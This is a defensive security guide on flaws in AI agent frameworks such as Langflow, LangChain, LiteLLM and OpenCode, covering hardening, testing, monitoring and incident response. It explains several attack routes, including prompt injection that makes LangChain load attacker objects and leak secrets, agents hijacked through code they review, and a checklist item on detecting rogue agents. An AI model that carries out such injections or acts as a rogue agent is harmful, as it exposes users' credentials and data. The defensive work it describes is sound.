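| CVE-2026-0768 | The code check runs Python from anyone | Up to 1.4.2 | Over 360 attempts on decoys |
| CVE-2026-33497 | A picture download can return other files | Before 1.7.1 | Requests from 275 addresses in late August |
| CVE-2026-5027 | An upload can write a file anywhere | Before 1.9.0 | Credential theft on a decoy |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login, combined with the code check | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | On the US government's list of exploited flaws since August 4 |
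| CVE-2026-93680 | Automatic login still gives anyone a session | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | None confirmed by early November |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Listing the server's MCP tools can lead to code execution | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | None confirmed by early November |

Upgrading Langflow to 1.13.0 is the only fix for the two October flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still has both. IBM doesn't say whether turning off automatic login protects older versions. Administrators who rely on automatic login need to prepare the existing account for a password before upgrading, or they risk being locked out. The automatic login setting is also worth checking after the upgrade, because a new default doesn't normally change a value that someone has set explicitly.

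CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that exposes the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who copied the key before the owner upgraded Langflow could still forge tokens afterward, so the owner also has to replace the key.

Patching only the flaws that governments list would have left large gaps. At the end of October, the exploited-vulnerabilities catalog kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, included six of the 13 Langflow flaws that VulnCheck had reported under attack. Some flaws had no patch. Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported a related Langflow flaw in July 2025, asked for a fix in October, and published the flaw in January 2026. Its only recommendation was to restrict access to the product.

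### Unsafe handling of saved data

Frameworks constantly save messages, memory and event records and load them again. Serialization turns a program's objects into text or bytes for storage, and deserialization turns the stored data back into objects. Deserialization is dangerous when the stored data can specify what kind of object the program creates, because creating some objects has side effects, such as sending a web request.

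LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key so that it can recognize them when it loads data. Cyata (2025), a security company, found that the saving functions did not escape outside data that contained the same key. An attacker could use prompt injection to put the key in one of the extra fields of a model's response, such as metadata. LangChain would save the field as ordinary data and later load it as one of its own objects.

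This flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in LangChain's core library and has a severity score of 9.3. It affected 12 common patterns of use, including some forms of event streaming, message history and caching. The library was downloaded about 98 million times in the month before the announcement. The missing step was in the code that saves data, but reviewers tend to look for this kind of flaw in the code that loads it. Cyata says the flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years.

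A list of permitted classes limited which objects an attacker could create, but by default the loader also filled in secrets from environment variables. Cyata found a permitted class that contacts a web address as soon as LangChain creates an instance of it. An attacker could use it to send a secret to their own server, even without seeing the model's answers. Cyata did not find a way to run arbitrary code through loading alone, although code could run if the application later used a template loaded this way.

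LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of the core library. The library now wraps ordinary data that contains the reserved key when saving it, and the loader no longer reads environment variables by default. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68665. Developers should check which version of the core library is installed, because other LangChain packages install it as a dependency.

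LangGraph, a related library for building agents, saves checkpoints so that an agent can keep its state between steps. The Substack author afadeev describes three flaws in the checkpoint code. CVE-2025-67644 is an SQL injection in the component that stores checkpoints in SQLite databases, and CVE-2026-27022 is a similar injection in the component for Redis databases. CVE-2026-28277 involves unsafe loading of data in MessagePack, a compact format, and can lead to remote code execution. According to the post, all three have patches, but the versions are not listed, so users should check each checkpoint package against its official advisory.

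The post also describes the three as a chain. Combining an injection with unsafe loading would be worse than either alone, because an attacker who can influence what the database returns may be able to choose what the framework loads.

### A compromised package

An attacker can also compromise a framework before anyone installs it. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application call different companies' models through one interface, so it often holds API keys for several companies. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that a LiteLLM release containing malware, version 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026. Version 1.82.8, which also contained malware, followed soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

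FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware stole credentials and could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. Forty minutes is enough to cause harm because many automated builds install the newest version of a package whenever they run.

The maintainers traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), which summarizes their findings, reports that users of the official Docker image were safe because the image pins its dependencies. The maintainers stopped releasing new versions while they reviewed the build process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they resumed on March 30 with version 1.83.0, built in a new pipeline with isolated environments and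 stronger checks.

The new pipeline did not prevent a second attack. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 21 an attacker compromised the release process and published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. This time the attacker also published to the Docker registry, so using the Docker image did not in itself protect users. The maintainers withdrew the release the same day, and earlier versions were safe.

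Pinning an older version would have avoided both attacks, as would waiting a day before installing a new release. Anyone who ran an affected version has to upgrade and also replace every credential the process could reach, because the malware may already have copied them.

### Counts of exposed servers

A server is exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet, vulnerable if it has a known flaw, and compromised if someone has broken in. Reports often confuse these terms, which can make a count of servers sound much worse than it is.

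The largest count comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 353,211 addresses that appeared to run one of 21 AI software projects. Only 63,243 responded. The researchers estimated from version numbers that 28,870 of these (45.6%) had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. The paper's introduction describes all 63,243 as affected, but its results support only the 28,870 figure.

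The researchers did not test the flaws or look for intruders, so even the 28,870 are not known to be compromised. Most are also not frameworks in the narrow sense. Three projects account for 91.6% of them: Ollama, which runs models; Open WebUI, which provides a chat page; and Dify, an agent builder like Langflow. Of the 16,077 Dify servers that responded, 8,809 (55%) appeared vulnerable.

The claim that attackers compromised about 7,000 Langflow servers appears to be a mistake. afadeev's post makes the claim without a source and attributes the break-ins to the LangGraph checkpoint flaws, although LangGraph and Langflow are separate projects. The Stack (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found the same number of Langflow servers exposed. Attackers may well have compromised some of them, but the number can't be determined from the Censys count.

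Other counts of Langflow servers are lower. BeyondMachines cited a Censys figure of about 466 exposed servers for 2025, and Wang and colleagues found 987 that responded. The growth to 7,000 may be partly real and partly due to different search methods. In summer 2026, Reiter and colleagues put the number of vulnerable servers in the hundreds. That number probably rose sharply in October, when IBM announced flaws in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

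VulnCheck also counted more than 15,000 successful attacks that used three of the Langflow flaws against its own decoys. These attacks are good evidence that attackers constantly search for Langflow, and a new server running an old version is likely to attract them soon. Because the targets were decoys, the count gives little indication of the number of victims.

### Hardening one deployment

Suppose the travel company runs its assistant in Langflow on a single cloud machine. The assistant serves the company's customers and three corporate clients, and has saved 10,000 conversations for each of the four groups. The editor and the customer chat share a public address, and automatic login is on. Langflow runs as root, with the model, booking and payment keys in its environment variables. One database account has access to all 40,000 conversations, and the machine can connect to any address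 on the internet.

A stranger who finds this server can take everything on it. Six steps reduce what an attacker gets:

| Step | What an attacker gets before the step | What the same attacker gets after it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on every interface | Any visitor is an administrator | A visitor gets nothing, and a stolen support login can view agents but not edit them |
| A private control plane | A stolen administrator login works from anywhere | The login works only from inside the company's network |
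| Safe data formats | Text planted in a conversation can expose the keys | The text can mislead the model but cannot create objects |
| Secrets outside the framework | Code in the framework can copy three keys | The code can make requests only while it has access, and only within set limits |
| Separate tenants | The code can read 40,000 conversations | It can read 10,000 |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The code can send data anywhere and download more tools | It can connect only to approved internal services |

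#### Logins and the control plane

Authentication has to cover every route into the framework, including file downloads and MCP connections. The safest arrangement is to put all routes behind a single check that refuses any request without a valid login. Exceptions are easy to get wrong, as AutoJack demonstrated. Langflow also had a default MCP setting that gave callers administrator rights without a login if the MCP Composer feature was on, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*.

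The travel company's customers need the chat but not the editor, so the company can put a small chat service on the public address and keep Langflow on a private network that employees reach through a VPN (an encrypted connection to the company's network). Either decoy attacker would then have needed another way into the network before using the Langflow flaws. This separation also reduces exposure while a flaw has no patch. It does not replace authentication, because an employee's browser or an agent on the private network may still load a hostile page.

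#### Saved data

The simplest safe format holds only text, numbers and lists. The framework's code checks this data against a fixed schema, then determines which objects to build from it. Developers should avoid Python's pickle format for anything an outsider might influence, because loading a pickle file can run code.

Signing saved data lets the framework detect changes made directly in the database. Signing would not have stopped the LangChain flaw, because LangChain itself saved the attacker's text and would have signed it too.

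#### A broker for the keys

Developers can move the three keys to a broker, a separate program that checks each request from the framework and attaches the right key before sending it on. An attacker inside the framework can still send requests through the broker but cannot steal the keys. The broker can also enforce limits, such as a maximum payment or a cap on model calls per hour.

The broker also needs a way to identify the customer each request is for. The company's login system can issue a short-lived token for the broker at the start of each session, and the broker can reject requests for any other customer's bookings. An attacker could then affect only the customers who are signed in during the break-in.

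Encrypting the keys inside the framework protects them much less, because the framework has to be able to decrypt them. Langflow's encryption was also flawed. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* explains that when the owner's secret was shorter than 32 characters, Langflow generated the encryption key with a random number generator unsuitable for security.

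A broker is a valuable target because it holds all the keys. LiteLLM, which can do part of a broker's job, has been compromised twice. The broker should therefore be small, have no public interface, and be updated only after someone has reviewed the new version.

#### Tenants

In a shared installation, a single missing check can expose one user's data to another. IBM reports that Langflow's memory component retrieved saved messages by session identifier without checking who owned the session, so a signed-in user could read someone else's chat (CVE-2026-9130). The flaw affected only servers with multiple users and automatic login turned off. IBM also reports that in versions up to 1.11.2, a user could reach another user's MCP connection because Langflow stored it incorrectly (CVE-2026-12763).

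The travel company can run four copies of the framework, each with a database account that can access only one group's conversations. A missing check in one copy can then expose a customer's conversations only to others in the same group. The company has to run and patch four copies instead of one, which is probably worthwhile for corporate clients with confidential travel plans. Running a separate copy for every individual customer would be hard to justify.

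#### Outgoing traffic and file permissions

Both decoy attackers relied on outgoing connections, one to send out the credentials and the other to mine cryptocurrency. If the framework can connect only to the broker and its own database, these steps fail. An attacker may still get data out through an approved service, as the postmark-mcp server did, so the broker should also limit where emails and files can go. Only the separate process that fetches hotel websites needs wider access.

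The framework should also run under an ordinary account that cannot change the application's files. Liu and colleagues edited the main file in both of their experiments, so this restriction would have blocked both as performed. A skilled attacker could instead change the running program in memory, but restarting from a clean copy would remove that change. Liu and colleagues took over 14 applications completely and gained root access through four of them, two of which were already running as root.

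The following sketch, for the container manager Docker Compose, shows how the pieces connect for one group of customers. It leaves out the database, the employees' VPN and the definitions of the secrets:

```yaml
services:
  chat:                  # the only service customers can reach
    image: travel-chat:2.4.1
    ports: ["443:8443"]
    networks: [public, front]

  framework:             # no service keys and no direct route out
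    image: langflowai/langflow:1.13.0
    user: "1000"
    environment:
      LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN: "false"
    networks: [front, inside]

  broker:                # holds the keys and enforces the limits
    image: travel-broker:1.3.0
    secrets: [model_key, booking_key, payment_key]
    networks: [inside, outside]

networks:
  public: {}
  outside: {}
  front:
    internal: true
  inside:
    internal: true
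```

Docker's internal networks have no route to the internet. The framework is on two of them, so it can reach the chat service and the broker but nothing outside. The chat service can reach the framework but not the broker, so someone who breaks into the public page still needs a login or another flaw to go further. A real deployment should identify each image by its cryptographic hash, since a publisher can point a version tag at a different image. The broker needs a firewall rule that limits its outgoing traffic to the model provider, the booking service and the payment service.

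A small team that can't do all of this at once should start by upgrading, turning off automatic login and taking the editor off the public internet. These steps might take an afternoon. Moving the keys to a broker takes longer, but it does the most to limit the damage once an attacker is inside. Until then, the team can give each key the narrowest permissions and lowest spending limit the service allows.

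## Testing, monitoring and responding

A travel company that has followed the steps so far has a trust boundary map, narrow tools, limited credentials and a private control plane. It still has to find out whether they work, partly by testing before launch and partly by monitoring. If a flaw in the framework later becomes public, the company also has to find out whether an attacker has already used it, which is usually the hardest question to answer.

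### Reading the code

*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, describes a static analyzer, a tool that examines a program without running it. The analyzer treats a model's output as tainted and follows it through Python code to any of 236 sinks. A language model then discards paths that no outsider can influence or that the code already makes safe. The analyzer made 114 reports on 4,772 GitHub repositories, of which the researchers judged 78 real and 36 (32%) false alarms. They sent 40 findings to maintainers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. The other maintainers may not have replied, but the count of 78 rests on the researchers' own judgment.

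TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith. Most of the difference arises because LLMSmith looks only for code execution flaws. Of the 22 flaws of that kind, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17.

Many mistakes are in configuration files rather than code. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, built a scanner that checks code and configuration files, including those that tell an application which MCP servers to start. They tested it on 22 samples containing 42 flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, so 13% of its reports were wrong. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms.

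These results probably overstate Agent Audit's performance, since its developers also wrote the benchmark. More than half of the flaws were exposed credentials or bad MCP settings, which general scanners mostly don't look for. Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function, so it can miss cases where a tool passes its argument to a helper function that runs a command.

A static report shows that a dangerous path may exist, but not that someone can use it. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) flagged 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories and could trace an input to only 41% of them. Of a separate set of 22 cases that Cui reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting a decision, and existing safeguards stopped the other 20. Those cases were not a random sample, so they don't give a general false alarm rate, but a team that treats every alert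 as a vulnerability will waste a lot of time.

### Running the agent

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many varied inputs and watching for harmful effects. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fuzzer called AgentFuzz and used it to test 20 popular open-source agents. AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and all 34 proved exploitable. LLMSmith found ten real flaws in the same agents, along with 332 false alarms.

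AgentFuzz raises few false alarms because it reports a flaw only after test data has reached a sink in the running program. It can still miss flaws. The researchers reviewed 83 sinks that it had passed as safe, a tenth of all those it examined, and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored harmful text during one exchange and acted on it in the next. One miss in 83 suggests about ten in total, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate.

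*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws that appear only when an agent combines tools, for example by downloading a file with one tool and running it with another. The researchers tested 20 agents with 998 tools and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of the flaws.

The paper gives no false alarm rate for the 365 flaws. It reports only a check on an earlier step, which found that 183 of 200 sampled tool combinations (91.5%) were real connections. Fixing the flaws would probably take well under 365 separate repairs, because the agents had only 199 tools containing a sink. Many flaws must therefore share a final tool with other flaws, and a check in that tool could stop several at once.

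Neither fuzzer tests for requests that exhaust an agent's memory, processor time or budget. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 flaws of that kind in 16 of 20 popular agents. A team has to test for them separately, and should set spending and time limits whatever the tests find.

### Testing MCP servers

VIPER-MCP analyzes a server's code for dangerous paths, then checks whether a model can be led to trigger them. Sun and colleagues ran it on 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far.

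They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had found to be free of this kind of flaw:

| Scanner | Harmless servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

The comparison favors VIPER-MCP because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%, which is still far lower than its rivals' rates. Cisco's scanner did badly partly because it judged tools by their descriptions, and these flaws are in the code.

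VIPER-MCP does not check for SQL injection, code injection, missing authentication or bad deployment settings, and it does not count tools whose purpose is to run commands. A clean result therefore does not show whether strangers can connect to the server.

The studies used different samples and meant different things by a false alarm, so this table is better for choosing a combination of tests than for ranking them:

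| Test | Sample | Flaws found | False alarms | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 22 samples, 42 known flaws | 40 | 6 of 46 reports | Data passed between functions |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 repositories | 78, by the researchers' count | 36 of 114 reports | Languages other than Python, code built while running |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34 | 0 of 34 reports | Harmful text stored for later |
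| ChainFuzzer | 20 agents, 998 tools | 365 | Not reported | Paths that the test environment blocks |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 server repositories | 106 | 0 of 130 harmless servers | SQL and code injection, authentication, settings |

### Testing one's own application

Published results can't replace testing the actual system. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covered 37 real applications and found them more vulnerable than the setups researchers usually test.

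Static analysis is fast enough to run on every code change. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines in under a second. Fuzzing takes longer, about 15 minutes per server for VIPER-MCP and 3.4 hours per agent for ChainFuzzer, so it is better suited to running before a release. It should run on a copy of the system with fake credentials and customers, since a successful test may delete a file or send an email.

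The most useful tests for a small team may be those that leave the model out. The team writes a harmful tool call, such as a request to cancel another customer's booking, and passes it directly to the framework as if the model had produced it. The test passes if the framework or the booking service rejects the call. It gives the same result every time and stays useful when the company changes models. It also tests the boundary that is independent of the model, whereas a test with a live model may pass only because the model happened to refuse.

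Scanners that use a language model need their own sandbox. The AI Now Institute warns that attackers can hijack an agent through the untrusted code it is checking, and then run code on the reviewer's machine.

### What collections of known flaws show

Test results depend on what the testers looked for, so it helps to compare them with flaws reported by many different people. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They found no new kind of coding mistake, and the most common ones included code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization. About one advisory in five had no fix when they collected the data.

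The researchers then labeled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of risks for language model applications from the security nonprofit OWASP. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) in 20, and prompt injection in 18. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and seven combined prompt injection, unchecked output and excessive agency. A team that closes such a report after fixing only the unchecked output may leave excessive permissions that an attacker could use through another flaw.

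Most flaws in this software don't involve the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and narrowed them to a final dataset of 116, called LiLCVE. Of these, 41 can be exploited only through a model's output or decisions, while the other 75 affect similar software but don't need the model. Ordinary patching is therefore still the most productive security work for an AI product.

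The 41 cases are unusually serious, with 21 (51.2%) rated critical. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions a model had written. Seven involved database queries written by a model, seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, and seven came from displaying or interpreting the model's output unsafely.

#### How well AI repairs these flaws

LiLCVE also tested automatic repair of the flaws, using five repair programs with up to four models each, for a total of 20 combinations. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and kept the application's normal features working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that need a model and 36.6% of the other 75. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 (54%).

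Without GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the average rises to 31%, and current models would probably do better. The most common failure was a patch that kept the feature working but left some attacks open. Other patches stopped the attacks but broke the feature.

One attempted repair in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, shows how this happens. The model's patch rejected database queries that contained certain words, including harmless queries that used one of them as a name. The maintainers' fix made the database refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded. Teams that use AI to write security patches should test each patch against several variations of the attack and against ordinary use.

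### Why vulnerability labels hide the model's part

A security advisory normally lists the affected package and versions, a severity score and a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of programming mistakes. None of these fields shows whether a language model is involved. Shifat and colleagues give the example of a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. Its advisory is correctly labeled CWE-94, code injection, but the label would be the same if the harmful text had come from an administrator's settings page in a program with no model.

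A team deciding what to fix first needs to know who can reach each flaw. If only administrators can reach a code injection flaw, the fix may be able to wait a week. If the vulnerable code takes its argument from a model that reads hotel reviews, anyone who can post a review may be able to reach the flaw. The advisory may look identical in both cases. LiLCVE had to rely on manual reading of descriptions, discussions and patches to identify the 41 flaws that need a model, because the records didn't reliably show which ones did.

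A more specific label, CWE-1426, now covers failure to validate the output of generative AI, as He and colleagues point out. It was not among the ten most common labels in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. Until people use it consistently, a team can note on each advisory whether model output can reach the flaw in its application and who can influence that output. Both facts should be available from the trust boundary map.

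### Monitoring the model's requests and the host

Microsoft recommends monitoring the model's inputs and requests alongside the host machine's activity and comparing the results. Each kind of monitoring can detect attacks that the other misses. If an injected review leads to a booking at the wrong hotel, the host behaves normally and only the record of tool calls shows anything odd. If a hostile web page connects directly to the control plane, as in AutoJack, the model may make no suspicious request.

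A useful record of a tool call might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-07-01T14:03:22Z",
  "session": "s-48213",
  "customer": "c-1907",
  "agent": "hotel-search",
  "framework_version": "1.39.4",
  "tool": "search_hotels",
  "tool_definition_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"},
  "decision": "allowed",
  "process_id": 7312
}
```

The process number and time let an investigator match the call with events on the host. The version and hash show which code and tool description were in use, which is hard to reconstruct months later. The framework should send these records to a separate machine as it writes them, because an intruder may turn off logging, as one did on a VulnCheck decoy.

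These signals are worth an alert:

| Signal | Level | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool the task doesn't need | Model's requests | Injected instruction | An unusual customer request |
| Many refused calls in one session | Model's requests | An attacker testing the limits | A badly written tool description |
| A very long or oddly formatted argument | Model's requests | Injection into a sink | Pasted text |
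| The agent process starts a command shell | Host | Remote code execution | A coding agent, or a maintenance script |
| A connection to a new address | Host | Stolen data leaving | A service that changed its address |
| A new file in a startup folder | Host | An attempt to survive a restart | A software update |

An agent starting a shell is a strong sign of an attack because most agents never need one. A hotel-search agent, for example, runs its own functions and contacts a few known services. An attacker who gets code running inside it usually wants to use the machine's other programs, and a shell is the easiest way to reach them. An alert for new shells also takes little effort to run because it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular prompt or flaw. The alert works poorly for a coding agent, which may start hundreds of shells a day. A team running a coding agent should confine its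 shells to a sandbox and alert on any started outside it.

An attacker can also steal an agent's keys without starting a shell. Code running inside the agent's process can read the keys and send them out over an ordinary web connection. Alerts on connections to new destinations may catch this, and limits on outgoing traffic may prevent it.

Microsoft published sample searches to find Semantic Kernel agents that have started shells or other suspicious programs. These searches need adapting before use. They match the framework's name in the process's path or command line, so they would miss an agent that runs as `python app.py` from a folder called `hotels`. Searching by the account or machine that runs the agent is more reliable. The samples also cover only the past 30 days, which is often too short.

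### Responding after a flaw becomes public

A patch prevents new attacks through the flaw but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Microsoft advises defenders to work out when each deployment was exposed, from the installation of a vulnerable version to the installation of the fix. The date of the public announcement doesn't affect this period, because an attacker may have known about the flaw earlier.

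Suppose the travel company has a separate hotel search agent built with the Python version of Semantic Kernel, and that it used the vulnerable in-memory search. These are hypothetical dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The agent goes live with a version older than 1.39.4 |
| June 15 | The company installs 1.39.4 |
| June 22 | An investigator begins searching the logs |
| June 24 | The company finishes replacing the agent's credentials |

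The agent was exposed for 105 days, from March 2 to June 15. A 30-day log search run on June 22 goes back only to May 23, so it misses the first 82 days of the exposure, or 78% of it. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, a full search goes back to March 24, which still leaves the first 22 days without records. The investigator should report those days as unknown rather than clean.

The end date for the log review depends on the log. A first break-in through this flaw must have happened by June 15, but an intruder could have remained on the machine after that. Stolen keys would have worked until June 24, so the company should check the booking, payment and model services from March 2 to at least that day for unusual use, such as purchases at odd hours or requests from unfamiliar addresses.

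#### Credentials and stored state

If the search finds anything suspicious, Microsoft recommends treating the host as compromised and replacing every credential and token the agent could reach. With 22 days of logs missing, the travel company should probably replace them even if the search finds nothing, because replacing keys is a small effort compared with the harm a stolen payment key could do. The list of credentials to replace is much easier to write before an incident, and it should include keys in environment variables, refresh tokens, database passwords, login keys for other machines, and any key the framework uses to sign sessions.

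If there are signs of a break-in, the company should first disconnect the machine, then save a copy of its disk and memory for the investigation, and then build a clean replacement. It should issue new credentials only after that, and only to the replacement, because an intruder who is still on the old machine could copy any new keys put there too.

The replacement also needs clean data. An attacker may have changed the prompt templates, the list of tools or the addresses of MCP servers, and the company can compare these with the versions in its code repository. Saved conversations and memory notes are harder to check, because customers also made legitimate changes to them during the same 105 days. A backup from before March 2 is safe from this flaw but lacks everything customers have saved since. The company could restore it, then add the later notes back as untrusted text after checking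 them for instructions. If that is too much work, the company could delete the notes from the period of exposure, which will annoy some customers but leave less data that an attacker might have altered.

### The OpenCode fix and silent patching

A company can start this work only if it knows that a flaw existed. Anomaly, the maker of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, fixed a serious flaw in the agent without telling users. According to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), the company Pillar Security reported the flaw privately at the end of August 2026. Anomaly fixed it on September 28 in version 1.18.33, with no CVE number or security advisory. Pillar Security made the flaw public on October 19.

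The flaw affected OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and Windows Subsystem for Linux. A remote MCP server could run code on a developer's machine while the machine was signing in to it. OpenCode passed a web address from the server to a component that opened it through PowerShell, a Windows command shell, without quoting it properly. Pillar Security rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Version 1.18.33 added a check on the type of address, but the researchers say the more important change was an update to the component, which now quotes the address correctly.

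Anomaly told the researchers that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. That is understandable for a local server but hard to defend for a remote one, which should never run code on the user's machine. Such disputes are not unusual. For example, Anthropic told OX Security that the way MCP starts local servers is intentional and that developers are responsible for checking the input.

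The silence put users at a disadvantage, whatever one thinks of the threat model. For 21 days, a fix was available but users had no particular reason to install it. Scanners that rely on CVE numbers and advisories could not flag the old versions. Because OpenCode is open source, an attacker could have compared 1.18.33 with the previous version and worked out what had changed. Even users who happened to upgrade on September 28 didn't know they had a period of exposure to investigate.

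A short delay in disclosing a vulnerability can be reasonable if most users update automatically and the details would mainly help attackers. The delay should end with an advisory that gives the affected versions, the fixed version, the conditions for an attack and the signs of an attack. Users can protect themselves a little by keeping an inventory of exact versions and reading the release notes of any framework that can run code. For OpenCode, searching the inventory for Windows machines with a version from 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 would have found the machines that the scanners missed.

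### An acceptance checklist

Before launch, someone has to decide whether the system is secure enough. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, can help the team check that it has not missed a whole class of risk. It is separate from the list for language model applications that Shifat and colleagues used. Some scanners report their findings under the agentic list's headings, and Agent Audit has rules for all ten. But a scanner can have a rule for a risk without covering all of it, so the checklist below requires evidence from the system itself.

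| What the team claims | Evidence to ask for | OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text can't complete a serious action alone | A refused test call for each serious action, with the model left out | ASI01, goal hijack |
| The model can request only approved tools | A tool list exported from the running system that matches the trust boundary map | ASI02, tool misuse |
| Credentials cover only the current customer and task | A booking service log showing a refused request for another customer's trip | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
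| Someone has vetted every outside tool | A lock file, stored description hashes, and the reviewer's name and date | ASI04, supply chain |
| Generated code can't reach the host or its keys | A test program in the sandbox that fails to read a key or reach an internal address | ASI05, unexpected code execution |
| Saved text stays untrusted | A planted note that the framework loads as plain text and that triggers no tool call | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
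| Agents check who is contacting them | A rejected request from an unregistered agent | ASI07, insecure communication between agents |
| One failure can't spread or spend without limit | A test that reaches the spending and call limits and stops | ASI08, cascading failures |
| Approval prompts show what will happen | A recording in which a changed price triggers a new prompt | ASI09, exploitation of human trust |
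| Staff can notice and stop a misbehaving agent | The alert from a harmless test shell, and the time staff took to disable the agent | ASI10, rogue agents |
| The team can investigate a break-in | Logs that go back to the first deployment, a list of credentials, and notes from a rehearsal | Relevant to all ten |

Government guidance supports several of these items but leaves the choice of tests to the organization. The joint guidance from six national security agencies is most relevant to ASI03. The first test leaves out the model because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that an attacker can use any of the model's tools. CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities helps teams decide what to patch first, but it has gaps on Langflow, so a team shouldn't wait for an entry before patching.

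A reviewer should not accept a policy document or a system prompt as evidence for any row, because neither shows what happens when someone breaks the rule. The evidence also goes out of date. After a new tool is added, the rows on tools, credentials and outside code need to be reviewed again, and a framework upgrade is a good reason to rerun every test. A new model should not change the result for the first row, and if it does, the system was relying on the old model to refuse.
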